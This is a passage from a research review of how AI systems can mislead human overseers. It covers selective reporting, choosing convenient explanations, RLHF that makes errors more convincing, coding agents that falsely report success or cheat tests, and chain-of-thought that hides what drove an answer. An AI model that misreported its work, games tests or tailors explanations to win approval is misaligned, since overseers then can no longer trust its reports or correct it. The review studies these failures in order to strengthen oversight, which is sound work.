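The figure of 80 approvals assumes that the overseer knows the reporting rule and that the agent is committed to it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver sees which investigation the sender has chosen, and the sender can't distort or conceal the result. The next table shows what happens to the 100 changes with and without these assumptions, for an overseer who requires a 50% chance of safety.

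| Reporting rule | What the overseer believes | Approved | Unsafe among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" only for safe changes | The truth | 40 | 0 |
| "Safe" for safe changes and two thirds of unsafe ones | The truth | 80 | 40 |
| "Safe" for every change | The truth | 0 | 0 |
| "Safe" for every change | That "safe" reports are always right | 100 | 60 |

Without commitment, an agent that knows a change is unsafe would rather report "safe" than follow the rule, so it always reports "safe". An overseer who expects this ignores the reports and rejects everything, which leaves the agent worse off than if it could commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, provided the receiver interprets the messages correctly.

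An overseer who misunderstands the rule doesn't have that protection, as the last row shows. This case is more worrying for AI oversight because an engineer who reads that a change passed every security test seldom knows how many insecure changes would also have passed.

Overseers could estimate the rule by giving the agent changes that they already know to be safe or unsafe and recording how often it reports "safe". A trained model that handles thousands of pull requests may behave consistently enough for the estimate to be useful. But a misaligned model that could tell these trials from real work might follow a different rule in each.

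Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment suggest another approach. Major medical journals consider a randomised clinical trial only if its researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A company could similarly commit to a set of tests before the agent writes its change, so that the agent can't choose them. The agent might still hide results, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that hiding results makes no difference if the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender discloses. The receiver can then treat a missing result as a bad one, as Grossman's buyers do.

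### Choosing how to interpret shared facts

Even an overseer who has seen all the evidence may rely on the system to interpret it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who add no facts and only propose an explanation of facts that everyone already has. In the paper's model, the person being persuaded adopts whichever explanation makes those facts most probable, given their prior beliefs.

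In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and starts out considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The rate has in fact stayed the same throughout, but the entrepreneur proposes that something changed after the second company, so that only the last three matter.

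| Account | Predicted chance of success | Probability of the record under this account |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate throughout | 57% | 1.7% |
| New rate after the second company | 80% | 8.3% |

The actual record is five times as probable under the false account as under the true one, so the investor adopts the false account. It fits better because the entrepreneur chose where to place the change after seeing the results. Similarly, if a test failed twice and then passed three times, a coding agent could attribute the failures to a test server fault that has since gone away. An engineer who reads the whole test log can still reach the wrong conclusion.

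More evidence doesn't always protect people from being misled. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer record gives the persuader more places to claim that something changed. False accounts are most persuasive when results are largely random, because any particular sequence of random results is improbable under the true account. Evidence does limit the persuader when it allows only one interpretation.

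Persuaders also face a trade-off, since accounts that fit the facts better tend to change beliefs less. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes a single free throw. Nobody could use the shot to convince a fan that the player is the next LeBron James. It would be strong evidence of greatness only if ordinary players almost never made free throws, and the fan knows that they make them all the time.

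The model assumes that receivers don't think of accounts themselves, have no prior view of which accounts are plausible, and ignore the persuader's freedom to choose one after seeing the data. Suppose instead that the investor in the example is 90% sure beforehand that the success rate is constant, and considers a change equally likely at each of the four points between companies. If the investor then weighs all five accounts by how well they fit, the predicted chance of success is 61%, much closer to the true account's 57% than to the entrepreneur's 80%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold in weaker form when receivers average over accounts or distrust biased persuaders.

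An engineer who knows the test server well may have firm views about which accounts are plausible, and so is less like the receiver in the model than an engineer who doesn't. The agent could also adapt its account to each reviewer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that persuaders do better with private, tailored messages than with one message for everyone.

### Choosing among explanations of the same model

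*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) finds a similar freedom of choice in tools that explain a machine-learning model's decision after the model has made it. Some tools score how much each piece of information contributed, and others name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. When a developer uses these tools to find faults in a model, everyone involved wants a helpful explanation, but a bank that has turned down a loan application wants one that the applicant can't use to contest the decision.

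Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so the designers of each explanation tool must choose what it measures. On a standard dataset of German credit applicants, each described by 20 attributes, they found more than 100 changes that would have reversed the decision for each applicant. The bank could truthfully cite any of these changes as an explanation, so if an applicant suspects discrimination, it can choose one that mentions only savings.

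The bank can also choose the tool, its settings, its comparison data and the model itself. In one test, two models made the same prediction for 94% of the cases in a diabetes dataset, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another, Bordt and colleagues trained one model to classify breast tumours with 96% accuracy and a second model of the same kind on random labels. The two models' explanations were hard to tell apart, so a reader could not have relied on them to judge whether a model had learned anything useful.

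These demonstrations used small datasets and simple models, and they measured how much choice providers have, not how often they exploit it. A language model that explains itself in prose probably has even more choice, because it isn't restricted to a fixed list of attributes.

### A misleading summary of a biased model

An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, shows how strongly the choice of explanation can affect people's trust. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students considered most relevant.

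Next, they produced three summaries of the model, each a short list of if-then rules that matched nearly all of its predictions. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see one of the summaries or the model's actual rules, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Match with the model's predictions | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
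| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and the two relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with the two relevant facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

The summary that won the most trust accurately described what the model predicted but not why. This is possible because people's attributes are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary can match every prediction while naming the wrong cause. If two attributes always rise and fall together, a summary can mention the acceptable one when the model uses only the other. Checking the summary against the model's predictions would never reveal this.

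The students had been told that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet most of those who saw a summary without race or gender trusted the model anyway. Every group received this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it made them more careful. With only about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The deployment was hypothetical, and judges who had to use the model might have asked more questions.

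Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that exploration works, but this result is what one would expect if the main problem is that the provider chooses what the overseer sees.

Bordt and colleagues go further and advise examiners to ignore the provider's explanations once they can query the model themselves. An examiner could choose a set of applicants, run the bank's model on them, and compare its decisions across groups. This suits a model that can make thousands of similar decisions in seconds. For a pull request, the nearest equivalent is for the engineer to write and run independent tests, which is slower.

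## How training for human approval makes errors more convincing

Premise 4 is that training, or the system's own aims, lead it to explain wrong outputs convincingly. A seller who leaves a label blank, or a bank that picks which reason to cite, has a stake in what people conclude. A language model may have no such stake and still learn to explain its errors convincingly, because training that rewards approval strengthens whatever behavior earns approval.

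### How rewarding approval selects convincing errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that developers might mean by a good output: it is correct, human raters approve it, or the reward model gives it a high score. Establishing correctness can take experts with unlimited time, which costs too much for training. Raters are cheaper, but they work under time limits, miss subtle errors and sometimes approve answers for sounding assertive. The reward model inherits these weaknesses, which affects training as follows:

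1. For each task, the model tries many outputs. Some are right, and the wrong ones vary in how easily a rater can spot the error.
2. Raters reject most of the obvious errors but approve many of the subtle ones.
3. The reward model learns from these verdicts to score subtle errors almost as highly as right outputs.
4. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, along with the style of explanation that came with them.

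A simplified calculation shows how training for approval affects the wrong acceptance rate. With the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point, training that fully succeeds multiplies the starting share of each kind of output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. It then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose β is 0.2 and the score equals the chance of approval, which is 90% for right outputs, 70% for subtle errors and 10% for obvious ones.

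| | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 50% | 92% | 1% | 10% |
| Subtle errors | 10% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Obvious errors | 40% | 1% | 79% | 15% |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 22% | 60% | 22% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs accepted per 100 outputs | 11 | 5 | 22 | 54 |

After training, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts rises equally on both tasks, because most of the remaining errors are subtle. On the easy task, the model also becomes much more accurate, so the overseer accepts fewer wrong outputs in total. On the hard task, where the model rarely finds the right answer, the overseer accepts more than twice as many as before. Neither result depends on what the model knows or intends.

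### Accident, selection and intent

A faulty pull request with a persuasive description could come about in three ways. In an accidental error, the coding agent misunderstands the login service and describes its change with its usual fluency. In selected persuasion, training has removed the errors that raters notice, so the engineer tends to miss those that remain. In deliberate steering, the agent works out what the engineer will believe and writes its description to win approval for a change that serves some other aim.

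One pull request seldom shows which of these happened, but comparisons across many could.

| Evidence | Accidental error | Selected persuasion | Deliberate steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance rate after approval training | Unchanged | Higher | Higher or unchanged |
| Where errors occur | Where the task is hard | Where the raters in training were weak | Where they serve the system's aim |
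| The agent learns that a reviewer will check a certain folder | No change | Little change, unless training taught it to adapt | Errors move to other folders |
| The same question with no approval at stake | Same error | Often the same error | The agent may answer correctly |

### The first direct demonstration

Wen and colleagues tested for selected persuasion by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers knew the right answers and had an average of 34 tests for each program.

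For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

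Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them and write tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Evaluation error | Wrong acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
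| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers using only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that rate can't come from a change in which tasks it failed. The trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

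Evaluators seem to have tried just as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer with the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people could not have caused the result, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who agreed blindly with the model. The three-minute limit is a stronger objection, because nobody can read several thousand words carefully in that time. Evaluators had to rely on the argument, and more time might have reduced the effect.

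Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that rewarding human approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors more convincing. On the questions, however, part of the difference arose because this training did nothing to improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

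### Missing information in the training

The strongest challenge to the experiment comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code. They found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. The code also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. When they repeated the training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. On the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

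They then reran one of the three settings, the questions with general preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing the task better. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters can't read every long document either.

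The criticism undermines the claim that standard RLHF, done properly, makes models more misleading. The experiment still demonstrates the hard task in the earlier calculation, where the model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot recognise it, so training improves the argument instead. Leaving out an available passage is a bug, but some overseers of advanced systems may be unable to recognise the right answer however carefully developers write the code.

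The rerun also leaves open the main question of whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. In the easy task above, accuracy also rises steeply, yet the wrong acceptance rate nearly triples. The models in the original experiment were small and are long out of date. Newer models make fewer errors, but they also argue better and are given harder work.

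Evidence from other systems supports the general mechanism, which Chandna and colleagues accept. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research that found raters preferred answers matching a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. AI judges can have similar weaknesses. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the predictions more accurate.

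### False claims beside genuine work

Yang and colleagues also measured how often coding agents make false or unsupported claims about their work. They checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done, and 37% of the reports contained at least one such claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

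Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update was unchanged. The tests really had passed, but that did not show that the upload had reached the right place.

Reports also leave out most of what agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with action logs in the same collection of 5,851 sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Any useful summary omits a lot, so these figures don't indicate deception. It is more worrying that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what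 it had done.

Neither study shows why this happens. Yang and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who credits claims of success without checking them may reinforce such claims, in which case training would be selecting for persuasion. But an agent that fails to notice its own mistake could produce the same false report by accident. To test their explanation, researchers would have to compare the same agent's reports before and after training on approval.

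### When stated reasoning omits the cause of an answer

Training for human approval does little to make a model's explanations faithful. Raters can't see what produced an output, so a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one that reads equally well receive the same reward.

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how even this text can mislead. If the reasoning is faithful, information from the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. But a model can also go straight from the prompt to the answer, in which case the steps may look like a sufficient argument even though changing them would not change the answer. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, writing the steps may also help the model compute something the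 words don't express, or the model may hide information in its choice of words.

To measure faithfulness, researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit a hint for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

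Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer would leave things out anyway. Either way, an overseer who reads only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

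A model's reasoning may be more likely to disclose the influence of a hint when the hint is in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded the decision less often when the same text came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it came in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. A coding agent gets most of its information from files and test results, so its reasoning may reveal less about what influenced it than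 tests with simple hints suggest.

Planted hints reveal only the influences that researchers thought to plant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues instead searched automatically for facts that changed seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but did not appear in the models' stated reasons. The search found known biases, such as gender and race, and new ones, such as how formally an applicant wrote.

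The newest models show no clear trend. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's internal tests show less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and those that publish some use different methods.

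### Whether errors gather where reviewers are weakest

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues applied the idea of selected persuasion to AI agents that do safety research. They assume the agents are not sabotaging anything, and argue that errors reviewers miss could still make a safety assessment convincing but badly wrong.

Errors concentrate where reviewers are weakest only if reviewers' approval shapes the agents' work. Approval has this effect in RLHF, but much training uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Skill learned that way might carry over to tasks that need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues answer that developers can't confirm that it does for tasks they have no reliable way to grade.

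Reviewers' mistakes must also follow a pattern for training to favour some errors over others. If every error had the same 20% chance of slipping past, all errors would earn the same average reward. The programming evaluators shared a habit of checking with a few simple tests, and the trained model's errors tended to be ones those tests missed. For research, Bowkis and colleagues point to misjudgements shared by whole fields, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief that light travels through an invisible "aether".

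The last condition is that training has removed noticeable errors faster than hidden ones, and current models fit it less well. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Yang and colleagues built an AI detector that found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in agents' reports when it could compare them with the record of the work. Training has evidently not gone as far as the calculation above assumes. The prediction is about harder tasks and stronger models, for which nobody has data yet.

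Concentration alone would not make AI research worse than human research, because human researchers also write for reviewers, and agents might make so few errors that fewer get through in total. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add other reasons for concern. One is that agents make different kinds of mistakes from people, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model under test. Another is that agents built from the same model may share errors. If each of ten safety studies had an independent 20% chance of being invalid, the chance that all ten were invalid would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false, that chance would be 20%.

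One practical way they propose to study the problem is to give non-experts work that experts can grade reliably. If approval training concentrates errors as they predict, the non-experts should catch a smaller share of the model's errors after training than before, even as the total number falls.

### Looking for intent

Researchers also look for intent in a model's reasoning to distinguish deliberate steering from persuasiveness that training selected for. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, checks whether an agent's reasoning shows that it noticed an opportunity to misbehave, recognised that taking it would be inappropriate, and justified its choice. An agent that misbehaves after all three steps probably has a problem with its values. If any step is missing, the agent may have misunderstood the situation, or its stated reasoning may not reflect how it made the decision,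 so the absence of stated intent is much weaker evidence than its presence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a related sign, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that reasons this way is taking its evaluator into account, but it may be doing so to meet the evaluator's standards honestly. The motive behind a plain falsehood can also be unclear. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied what it had done, but the denial alone was not enough to tell whether the agent had an aim of its own or had learned that reassuring reports succeed.

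Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a type of detector that had almost perfectly identified bad behaviour in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no deceptive intent to detect, or the detector may work only on deception that researchers plant.

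Models that training has made persuasive might also begin to steer overseers deliberately. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic found that models that had learned reward hacking on coding tasks later behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests. The experiment did not test whether learning to win human raters' approval for wrong answers has the same effect.

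## Changing what the overseer sees, and when

A company that can't retrain its coding agent can still decide what the engineer sees. It could replace the agent's description with test logs, or show a case against the change next to the case for it. It could also hide the description until the engineer has looked at the code, or send the engineer only the changes where the agent's confidence is low. Researchers have tried versions of all four, and none of them needs a second AI to argue against the first.

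### Evidence in place of reasons

One way to counter premise 3 is to show the overseer quotations or test results without the system's interpretation of them. It may be easy for a system to argue for a wrong answer but hard for it to find genuine evidence for one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made an early comparison of evidence and explanations. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw one of the following:

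- ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program
- a short explanation from ChatGPT, including its verdict
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the paragraphs and the single explanation together

ChatGPT had read the same ten paragraphs, and the verdict in its single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from these rates. Agreement with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, even for groups that never saw it.

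| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

People averaged 74% accuracy with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, and the explanation cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Adding the explanation to the paragraphs seems to have brought back some of this overreliance, although the drop in accuracy from 54% to 43% could be due to chance. Each group had only 16 people, so the differences in d′ are too small to rank the four kinds of help. The differences in threshold are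 larger, and the threshold was lowest in the two groups that saw a single explanation.

The search program found all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. When some evidence was missing, people judged less accurately, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. The program left this evidence out by accident, but a misaligned system that chose the paragraphs could do so on purpose.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task closer to real oversight, in which people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained an AI fact-checker to help. For each sentence, it

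1. split the sentence into separate factual claims,
2. searched the web for evidence about them,
3. selected quotations from the pages it found,
4. explained what the evidence implied about each claim, and
5. judged each claim and the sentence as a whole.

Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took its most common judgement as the answer, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers compared displays on these 280 sentences because these were the ones worth sending to people.

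Each step had a separate output, so the researchers could show or hide each one. They tested ten groups, averaging 72 people. Nine groups each saw a different display, and the tenth had no help. Only one display reliably raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and the selected quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or judgement. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had got right. On sentences it had got wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the display, so the quotations did no detectable harm. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.18 while the threshold changed little.

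People who also saw the reasoning and judgement scored 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the judgement with only a confidence score also caused overreliance. Showing the judgement alone did not significantly increase overreliance, though people were slightly less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong.

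People saw a display stating that every quotation came word for word from a web page, but warning that the evidence might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". Even accurate quotations can mislead if the system leaves out contradictory ones, as when the coding agent lists only the tests that passed. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference to accuracy, so the benefit seems to have depended on the selection, which a misaligned system could use to mislead people.

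Jain and colleagues point out that the fact-checker may have found good evidence and then misjudged it, which would explain why its quotations did no harm when its judgement was wrong. A misaligned fact-checker would choose quotations that supported the wrong judgement, and no group in the experiment saw only such quotations. The experiment therefore supports showing evidence to protect against accidental errors. To protect against a misaligned system, the company would also have to prevent the system from selecting the evidence, for example by fixing the list of tests in advance or using a separate search program.

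The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, when many people in the same pool had more experience, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display with reasoning, judgement and confidence lowered overall accuracy. A company that tested a review screen only once, on new reviewers, could keep using it after it had started to make them less accurate.

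### Arguments for both answers

If a supportive explanation makes overseers more willing to accept an answer, also showing them an explanation for the opposite answer might cancel some of that effect. The same system writes both explanations, and neither is a reply to the other. This approach targets premise 2.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, explanations for both verdicts raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. The second explanation made people less willing to follow ChatGPT, but as the table shows, d′, which measures how well they could tell when to follow it, was almost the same with one explanation (0.74) as with two (0.76).

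Participants' comments suggest why. In about 42% of cases, they chose the side that seemed more convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting text repeated that he was third and the opposing text said he was fifth, so a reader who couldn't look it up had little basis for choosing between them. In another 27% of cases, both texts led to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side when told to. Those failures gave readers a useful clue, but a more capable model would be less likely to fail in this way.

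Jain and colleagues tried a similar display, with two complete sets of evidence, reasoning and judgement that reached opposite conclusions. It caused no detectable overreliance, but it also didn't help people when the fact-checker was right. The text was twice as long as in any other display, and the researchers suspect people may have ignored it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for both answers on people who knew that the AI was usually right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered, talked to an early ChatGPT model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for each answer before the conversation. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly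 when the researchers asked it directly.

Talking to the model raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Reading both arguments did not reliably improve overall accuracy, but it did make people more cautious. Someone who began undecided would, on average, have become 74% sure of the model's answer after reading them, compared with 83% without them. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. They found no sign that the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which fits Si and colleagues' result.

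Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer in the conversation. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. A competent deceiver would contradict itself less often, so skill at drawing out contradictions may not carry over to more capable systems.

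A misaligned system can get around this remedy more directly. It writes both cases, so it can make a strong one for the answer it wants and a weak one for the other. The coding agent could object to its own change only on formatting grounds, and the engineer would believe they had considered both sides.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

People in the first study could not consult outside sources, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study that allowed it. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, gave a second estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final one. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

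The lists didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and in the first of two waves they did slightly but significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have worked. But a system that suggests what to check can also steer the overseer away from its errors. An agent hiding a flaw in its password handling could suggest that the engineer check the speed of the login page.

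More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened in both groups, and also in the second wave, where people earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one. Similarly, an engineer who checks ten sentences in a pull request description and finds them accurate could come to trust an eleventh that is wrong.

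Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as those who had GPT-4's help. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study and two others were near the bottom, but ten people are too few for a firm comparison. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the researchers stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence on whether other oversight methods can work.

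Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. That result had suggested that non-experts could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. But on the factual questions, people sent more messages on average when their final answer was wrong (5.6) than when it was right (4.5), and the gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment. This may be because hard questions led to longer conversations. They suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

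This strategy can produce good scores without any real oversight. Suppose people know the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not they know the answer. If they copy the model on the rest, they will score 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 82.5% without evaluating any arguments. Once the model knows everything they know, this strategy can't score higher than the model alone. The pattern didn't appear in the reading comprehension questions from the same experiment, so deference may not explain the gains there.

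### Deciding before seeing the advice

Delaying the explanation, so that the overseer has already begun to think independently when it arrives, also attacks premise 2. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

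Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines these three delays because the researchers found no significant differences between them.

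| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the suggestion reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's errors than those who had no AI. The delay improved accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of photographs the AI got wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, so people with delayed suggestions must have done about five points worse when the AI was right. The delay seems to have worked partly by making people less willing to follow any advice, good or bad.

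People rated the delayed designs as more complex. Across all the designs with AI help, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its suggestion was wrong. A company that chose its review screens based on engineers' preferences could therefore end up with the screens that protect it least against wrong suggestions.

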